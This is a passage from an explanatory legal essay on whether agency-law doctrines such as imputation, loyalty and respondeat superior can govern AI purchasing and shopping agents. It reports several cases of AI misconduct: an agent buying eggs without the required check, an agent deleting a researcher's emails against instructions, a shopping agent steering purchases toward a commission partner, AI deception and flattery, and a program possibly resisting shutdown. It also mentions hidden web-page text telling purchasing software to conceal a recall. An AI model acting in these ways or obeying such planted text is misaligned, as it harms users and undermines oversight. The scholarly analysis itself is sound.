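Omar might instead hear about the recall from another baker at a party. Nobody has notified Ruth, but her legal position may still change because Omar's knowledge may be imputed to her. Under § 5.03, the law treats a principal as having notice of what her agent knows, and of what he has reason to know, but only where the fact is material to the work he does for her. The safety of the flour is plainly material to a purchasing manager's duties. If Ruth's bookkeeper had been at the party instead, it would be less clear whether the recall was material to the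 bookkeeper's duties.

Imputation, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls a quintessential legal fiction, has real consequences. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), which the American Law Institute summarises, homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging, which the roofers opened. The Eleventh Circuit held that the roofers' notice of the terms counted as the homeowners' notice, so the homeowners could not plead ignorance of the manufacturer's offer.

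Imputation can make an honest principal liable for fraud. In DeMott's example, an agent sells a collector's painting as a Vermeer, knowing it is a forgery. The collector believes it is genuine, but the buyer can sue her for fraud because the law treats her as knowing what her agent knew. Ruth would be in the same position if Omar sold some of the recalled flour to a café and assured the owner it was safe.

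An agent cannot protect her principal by ignoring warning signs, because what she has "reason to know" is imputed to the principal along with what she knows. DeMott imagines an estate agent who sees piles of sawdust around a building, recognises them as a sign of termites and decides not to check. Her reason to know about the termites is imputed to the seller. If she had never visited the building, there would be nothing to impute, and the seller could be liable only if he owed the buyer a duty to inspect and had left the inspection to her.

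Courts disagree about whether it matters where the agent learned the fact. In an English case from 1884, a company secretary learned at a family gathering that someone had a claim over certain shares in the company. The court refused to impute this knowledge to the company because he was not there on its business. DeMott reports that most American courts ask only whether the fact is material to the agent's duties. The opinion in *Dye* uses a narrower test, which the roofers easily met, covering only what an agent learns while acting within the scope of his authority.

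A principal also does not have notice of something her agent has forgotten by the time he acts for her, though some courts presume that he still remembers anything he learned recently. Imputation does not cover facts the agent must keep confidential for somebody else, such as what a lawyer knows about another client's affairs.

### The agent who keeps quiet

Omar should have told Ruth about the recall. Under § 8.11, which Kolt quotes, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Joseph Story, whose treatise on agency first appeared in 1839, explained why the law treats an agent's knowledge as the principal's by presuming that the agent had passed it on.

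DeMott considers that explanation incomplete. Ruth cannot escape imputation by proving that Omar told her nothing, or even that he kept quiet on her instructions. DeMott instead explains imputation by the fact that principals choose their agents and set their incentives. Without imputation, Ruth could encourage Omar to keep bad news to himself, profit from his silence, and plead ignorance if the news came out. Mechem (1908), in *Notice to, or Knowledge of, an Agent*, quotes a leading case in which the court similarly feared that the opposite rule would "give shelter and encouragement to all kinds of fraud".

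This helps explain the exception, now in § 5.04, for agents who act adversely to their principals. Suppose Omar says nothing because Ruth pays him a bonus for avoiding waste, and throwing the flour away would cost him the bonus. His silence is selfish, but imputation still applies because it is a predictable result of how she pays him. If the mill instead bribed him to stay silent, the cause is outside the arrangement between Ruth and Omar, so she does not have notice of what he knew. If she then claims a refund, the mill cannot reply that she knew about the recall and kept the flour anyway.

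The law can impute Omar's knowledge to Ruth despite the bribe. If Omar, still in the mill's pay, sells recalled flour to the café in the bakery's name, the café's owner can rely on imputation as long as she reasonably believed that he had authority and had no reason to suspect him. The law also imputes his knowledge to Ruth if she finds out what happened and keeps the café's money. But Omar cannot defeat Ruth's own claim against him by arguing that his knowledge is imputed to her.

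The scope of the exception matters most in corporate fraud. After senior managers commit a fraud that harms their company, new managers often sue its auditors, lawyers or bankers for failing to stop it. The defendants argue that the company knew about the fraud through its old managers and cannot sue over its own wrongdoing. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, says the exception covers only conduct entirely adverse to the principal. The defendants have historically won these cases, but he thinks the Restatement may have changed this settled law.

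### A recall notice in the logs

Suppose the bakery again uses the purchasing software instead of Omar. The mill posts the recall on its website, and the software reads the page while checking prices. It records the recall in its log, but nobody at the bakery opens the log, and Ruth keeps selling bread made with the flour.

If the mill had emailed a formal notice to the address Ruth gave it for orders, she could hardly deny receiving it just because software was handling the inbox. The web page is a harder case because section 5.03 covers what an *agent* knows. A court would have to extend the section by analogy and then decide what information to treat as known to the software.

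Chopra and White discuss at length how to attribute knowledge to artificial agents. Kolt cites that discussion and thinks it reasonable to require AI agents to disclose material information to their users, but finds it unclear how to determine what such an agent "knows" or "should know". How to find out what knowledge a model has retained, and whether its outputs accurately reflect that knowledge, is an open scientific question.

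Kolt's objection is strongest for facts that a model may have picked up in training. If the training data included an old news story about the mill's hygiene, it would be very hard to establish whether the system "knew" about it when it placed an order. The objection is weaker for the log, because anyone can read the line and check its date. A court could ask whether a competent purchasing manager who had seen the same web page would have realised that it mattered, without deciding anything about the model's inner state. Kolt also cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that the law can hold people liable for what AI agents do by ascribing intentions and applying objective standards, even if the agents have no intentions.

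Some of the limits on imputation would need rethinking, though. People forget things, but a log may keep a fact long after the model has lost access to it. Under American law, it usually doesn't matter where an agent learned something. Applying that rule to AI agents would produce strange results, since the same model may work for thousands of bakeries. Ruth should not have notice of a recall just because a copy of the model read about it while working for a competitor. It would make more sense to count only the information available to her own system.

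A court could avoid most of this by asking what Ruth herself knew or had reason to know. On DeMott's account, a person has reason to know what she could reasonably infer from facts she already knows. An unread log entry probably does not meet that test, unless Ruth had ignored an alert about it. But she may owe her customers a duty to check for recalls. If she does, and she left the checking to software that missed one, the court would not need to decide what the software knew, because she would be liable in the same way as the seller whose estate agent never inspected the building.

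If Ruth instead knows about the recall and lets her software, which has no information about it, sell the flour to the café, she is liable based on what she knew. The same rule applies to a principal who withholds information from a human agent. DeMott calls such an agent an "innocent instrumentality" and compares him to a printed catalogue that the seller knows is wrong.

A gap remains where liability requires actual knowledge. Suppose the software sends the café an assurance that the flour is sound, although the recall is in the software's log. If Omar had sent it knowing of the recall, Ruth would be liable for fraud, but here no person knew that the statement was false. The café could still sue for breach of warranty, which does not depend on knowledge, or perhaps for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. It would mainly lose the chance of punitive damages.

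The reasons for imputation seem to apply to software at least as well as to people. Ruth decides which facts the system should bring to her attention, and she could switch off the alerts. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* describes agency as a technology and argues that a principal who chooses to use it must bear the foreseeable consequences. A busy system may log thousands of lines a day, far more than Omar could have told her, but the materiality test would exclude most of them. A more serious worry is that businesses would keep fewer logs if every entry could count against them. It would be better to ask what a careful business would have set the system to report, because deleting the logs would not help Ruth under that test.

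If courts extended imputation to software, they would also need an equivalent of the bribed agent. The mill cannot bribe a program, but it could hide text on its web page instructing purchasing systems not to report the recall. DeMott's explanation of the exception could cover this without any finding about the software's motives, since the mill's interference, not anything Ruth had set up, would have caused the silence. It would be different if Ruth had told the system not to bother her with news from suppliers.

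## What do scholars take from agency law if an AI system is not a legal agent?

The rules on authority, delegation and knowledge all assume a legal agent, so a court would have to stretch them to cover Ruth's purchasing software. Many scholars who write about AI agents borrow from agency law without claiming that software falls under it.

### A list of problems

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and says he is not examining whether it applies to AI agents. Legal scholars had already used agency law this way to study people whose status as agents was doubtful, such as securities analysts. In one of his examples, an AI is told to start with $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell, and how to win customers.

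The first problem Kolt identifies, drawing mainly on economics, is information asymmetry, where the agent knows things the principal does not. An employer cannot easily tell how good a job applicant is or, after hiring, how well the employee has worked. Someone who gives Suleyman's task to an AI agent is in the same position. Kolt adds that goals that are hard to write into an instruction are usually also hard to check. A bank statement shows the user the profit, but not whether the system misled customers to earn it. He thinks an agent's duty to be honest with the principal has become relevant to software because AI systems can already deceive people, withhold information and flatter them.

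Kolt includes authority because instructions are always incomplete. A rule against breaking the law would help, but it would not settle which customers to target or how hard to press them. He looks to how human agents interpret instructions, which sometimes includes asking the principal. He also cites research on building AI systems that are uncertain about what their users want and therefore more likely to check.

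*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a small failure of this kind. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, was supposed to ask before taking any significant or irreversible action. A Washington Post reporter found that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including tax and delivery, without asking. A human assistant would probably have guessed that nobody wants to pay that much for eggs and checked first. But an assistant who asks about every purchase isn't much use, so Desai and Riedl want more research on when an AI agent should ask.

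The remaining problems on Kolt's list are loyalty and delegation. Delegation is a problem because AI agents can start other AI agents and hire people, which leaves the user knowing even less about what is happening.

### The duty of loyalty

Under § 8.01 of the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency relationship. The next four sections apply this duty to particular situations that could tempt an agent to breach it.

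Section 8.02 forbids Omar to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with a deal he makes for Ruth, or to otherwise profit from his position. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, gives the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, finds them for $9,000, and keeps the difference. Under § 8.03, Omar may not take the other side in a deal with Ruth, for instance by negotiating on behalf of the mill. Section 8.04 bars him from competing with the bakery or helping its competitors while he works for her, and § 8.05 bars him from using her property or confidential information, such as her recipes, for his own purposes or a third party's.

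Ruth can consent to any of this under § 8.06, but only if Omar acts in good faith and tells her the facts that would affect her decision. If he breaches the duty, he may have to hand over his profit, forfeit pay he has already earned, and in some cases pay punitive damages.

Because Omar owes Ruth a duty of loyalty, she can tell him to "keep the storeroom stocked" without listing everything he must not do. Otherwise, she would have to forbid him to take commissions, buy from a cousin at a high price, or sell the mill a list of her customers, and he could exploit anything she forgot. A comment to § 8.01 gives this as a reason for the duty, since a principal who can count on loyalty need not attach a prohibition to every grant of authority.

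Kolt thinks users of AI agents need similar protection because they cannot foresee every way a system might act against them and may not know that a conflict of interest exists. But he admits that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the same task as AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Engineers can therefore take a goal from agency law, but they still have to work out how to build a system that meets it.

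### A shopping agent on commission

Suppose Ruth tells an AI shopping agent to find a particular mixer for less than $500. In an example from Riedl and Desai, the system finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the system has a deal with that seller. They call this the "agentic loyalty problem". Ruth gets the mixer she asked for within her price limit, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that already uses this business model and receives a 20% commission.

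If Omar had chosen the $450 mixer in return for a commission, he would have breached § 8.02, which forbids such a benefit whether or not Ruth overpays. If he had also been working for the seller, § 8.03 would apply. Section 8.05 would cover the use of Ruth's shopping history for somebody else's marketing, which Kolt worries AI agents may do.

The company might reply that its terms of service mention "compensation from partners". A similar disclosure would be a poor defence for Omar, who would have to tell Ruth enough for her to judge the arrangement. She would want to know that commissions could lead him to pass over a cheaper offer.

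A more basic reply is that software has no self-interest for a duty of loyalty to restrain. Margaret Radin wrote in 2000 that computers "do not embezzle", and Bellia wrote a year later that a bot is not a utility maximizer. Kolt, who quotes both, thinks the evidence that AI systems pursue their own interests is limited but growing. But the shopping example involves a conflict of interest even if the system has no interests of its own, because the commission goes to its developer.

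This rejoinder seems right about where the conflict of interest lies, though it leaves a legal problem. The developer is a person and could owe Ruth a fiduciary duty, but renting her software does not by itself create one. Jack Balkin, quoted in Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), would place the duty on the company that makes, sells and operates the robot. Imposing it on an ordinary software supplier would probably require a contract term or a new statute.

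### Requirements for engineers

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", much like a statement of what a program must do. They look for ways to meet it with engineering because they think rules designed to discipline people will not work on software.

One comparison of agency law and computer science finds that both fields think of an agent as acting for somebody else, and both accept that nobody can write complete instructions for an agent that operates in the real world. The differences mostly concern how the agent is controlled. A legal agent consents to the role, while people build and launch a program without its consent. A human agent who exceeds his authority may be liable, but in the standard computer-science model the program faces no consequences. However, an employee can easily ignore an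 instruction to report back, and a program has much less room to do so.

Computer scientists' theory of agents also leaves out third parties, whom agency law covers. If Omar says he is buying for someone he won't name, or hides that he is buying for anyone, he normally becomes a party to the contract along with Ruth (§§ 6.02 and 6.03). The mill could not check the credit of a buyer it had never heard of, so it may rely on Omar's. This rule gives Omar, but not software, a reason to be open about Ruth. However, a seller's website can refuse an order until the software supplies a name and a valid payment method.

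Desai and Riedl rely heavily on such checks. Programs generally deal with each other through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which set out what requests one program may make of another and in what form. Desai and Riedl imagine an absent-minded historian who asks an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and sets no price limit. The system finds a rare book for $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been pushing each other's prices up. (A book about flies did reach that price on Amazon in 2011.) When the system places the order, the card company's API reports that the historian's credit limit is too low, and the sale fails without anyone having to threaten the software.

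The example is convincing for absurd purchases but less so for ordinary bad ones. If Ruth's card allowed it, an $8,000 flour order would go through whatever cap she had typed into the software, unless the payment system also enforced that cap. Some newer AI agents can also control a mouse and keyboard or type commands directly, so they depend less on APIs set up for them. Desai and Riedl answer that such systems still have to get past logins and payment checks.

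Their second tool is training. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl mainly object that these three goals do not cover conflicts of interest. A system that pays $350 for a record player available elsewhere for $300 has been helpful, has harmed nobody in the usual sense, and may have said nothing false. They also point to the rules for model behaviour that OpenAI published in February 2025, which ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. A shopping agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers would therefore be following the rules.

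They propose that training should also aim for loyalty and for disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone. Simply putting the user first would not work, because ranking the user lower also helps a system refuse a user who wants to defame somebody. Kolt also does not want AI agents to have "single-minded loyalty" to their users, since that could harm everyone else. A narrower requirement, that a developer's commercial interests must not affect what the system buys for a user, would avoid most of this difficulty and be fairly easy to test. An auditor could offer the system identical mixers at two prices and see whether a commission changed its choice.

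### Making somebody pay

Lior is concerned with accidents and borrows a rule from agency law about who compensates the victim. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment (§ 2.04). A tort is a wrong, such as careless driving or defamation, for which the victim can sue without a contract. If Omar carelessly hits a cyclist while driving the bakery's van to the mill, Ruth must pay even if she chose and supervised him with great care. She is not liable under this rule if he was on a frolic, such as taking the van to the beach for the day. The rule covers only employees, meaning agents whose principal has the right to control how they do the work, so it would not normally cover an independent haulier.

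Lior would treat an AI system like an employee and hold the human principal strictly liable for the damage it does. She describes AI systems as "judgment-proof", because a victim who won a case against one would have nothing to collect. The principal can take precautions, which the victim usually cannot, and can also buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Lior argues that rival analogies, such as defective products or dangerous animals, also make a human liable for something that cannot be held liable itself. She uses "agent" without implying that software has rights or duties. She calls AI systems instruments of the people who use them, which is very close to the Restatement's position.

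Under respondeat superior, however, Ruth is liable only if Omar committed a tort. If he was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved into him, she owes nothing. Software has no legal duty to be careful, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless, or else drop the requirement of fault. Dropping it would make Ruth liable for more accidents when she uses software than when she employs Omar.

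Kolt suggests that a court could use the standard in § 8.08, under which an agent owes the principal the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more if the agent has special skills. He also warns that if specialised AI agents had to meet a higher standard than general ones, the richest developers might avoid building them and leave the work to companies that would do it less safely.

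Kolt borrows two more tort rules. Under § 7.04, a principal is liable for an agent's tort if the agent had actual authority for the conduct or the principal later ratified it. Under § 7.05, a principal is liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. He would create a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

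An incident that Desai and Riedl mention shows how the two rules differ. OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving and deleted some of her emails. Suppose the emails had belonged to a client. Section 7.04 would not help the client, because the researcher had not authorized the deletion. A rule like § 7.05 would let the client argue that the researcher was careless to give the system access to the mailbox, or to leave it running without a quick way to stop it. The client could make a similar argument about the developer's design.

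According to a comment to § 7.05, conduct is not negligent unless harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict. The difficulty may be smaller than he suggests, because courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. After one widely reported case of deleted emails, the next user would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable.

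### Does autonomy let operators escape?

Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, makes an argument about torts that resembles Chesterman's about extreme purchases. A principal's liability depends on how much control she has over the agent, so the more autonomous the agent, the less likely she is to be liable. Operators of AI systems could then avoid liability by failing to control those systems.

This would be a serious flaw if § 7.04 were the only rule. But respondeat superior depends on the right to control an employee's work, and Ruth keeps that right even if she never looks at what her software is doing. Under § 7.05, her failure to supervise the software would be a reason to hold her liable. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would block Oliver's result directly with the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

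The objection is stronger when a court borrows the limits of agency law along with its rules. A company could then argue that its software had acted on its own, like Omar on his trip to the beach. Desai and Riedl share this worry and expect more companies to argue as Air Canada did about its chatbot if the law treats software as an independent agent. That is a good reason to keep calling the software a tool, even while using agency law to decide what its owner should have done.

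### Does agency law add anything?

Kolt also quotes Shawn Bayern, who argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected actions by algorithms and creates new ambiguities. Many of its rules concern the agent's own liability, which is meaningless if the agent is not a person.

His criticism matters little for Kolt's list or Desai and Riedl's specification, because no court has to apply either. It is a bigger problem for Lior, whose rule requires a court to identify the principal. If Ruth rents her software from one company and that company uses a model trained by another, all three have some control. Lior would hold those in control liable and accepts that there may be several. Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. His test is easier to apply to a chain of companies, but it hardly depends on agency law.

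Kolt objects that agency law relies on incentives, monitoring and penalties designed for people. A bonus does not motivate software, and Oliver points out that programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Better incentives also would not fix the many failures of AI agents that come from incompetence. AI agents are hard to monitor because they work so fast and because people use them partly to do things better than people can. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults. Prison and a bad reputation do not deter a program, and switching it off could be expensive, or the program might resist.

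Desai and Riedl think Kolt gives too much weight to the tools used on humans. Software can record what it does, and other software can block its payments. Fines and lawsuits still work on the companies that build and run it. These answers work well for Ruth's flour orders but less well for Suleyman's task, because a spending limit cannot detect whether the system made its million dollars honestly, and somebody would still have to read the records and judge.

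### Which doctrines scholars have taken up

| Doctrine | Who singled it out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform the principal (§ 8.11) | Kolt | Users cannot easily see what an AI agent can do or has done |
| Interpreting instructions (§ 2.02) | Kolt; Desai and Riedl | Instructions are always incomplete |
| Apparent authority (§ 2.03) | DeMott | It could apply to the people who deploy AI tools |
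| Subagents (§ 3.15) | Kolt | AI agents can start other AI agents and hire people |
| Loyalty (§§ 8.01–8.05) | Kolt; Desai and Riedl | Developers may profit at users' expense, and common training goals do not cover this |
| Disclosing the principal (§§ 6.01–6.03) | Desai and Riedl | Third parties need to know whom they are dealing with |
| Respondeat superior (§ 2.04) | Lior | Software cannot pay, while its principal can take precautions and insure |
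| Authorized or ratified torts (§ 7.04) | Kolt | It covers some of the cases in which users should answer for harm |
| Negligent selection or supervision (§ 7.05) | Kolt | It extends liability to choices about design, deployment and oversight |
| Standard of care (§ 8.08) | Kolt | It suggests how careful an AI agent should be in a given field |
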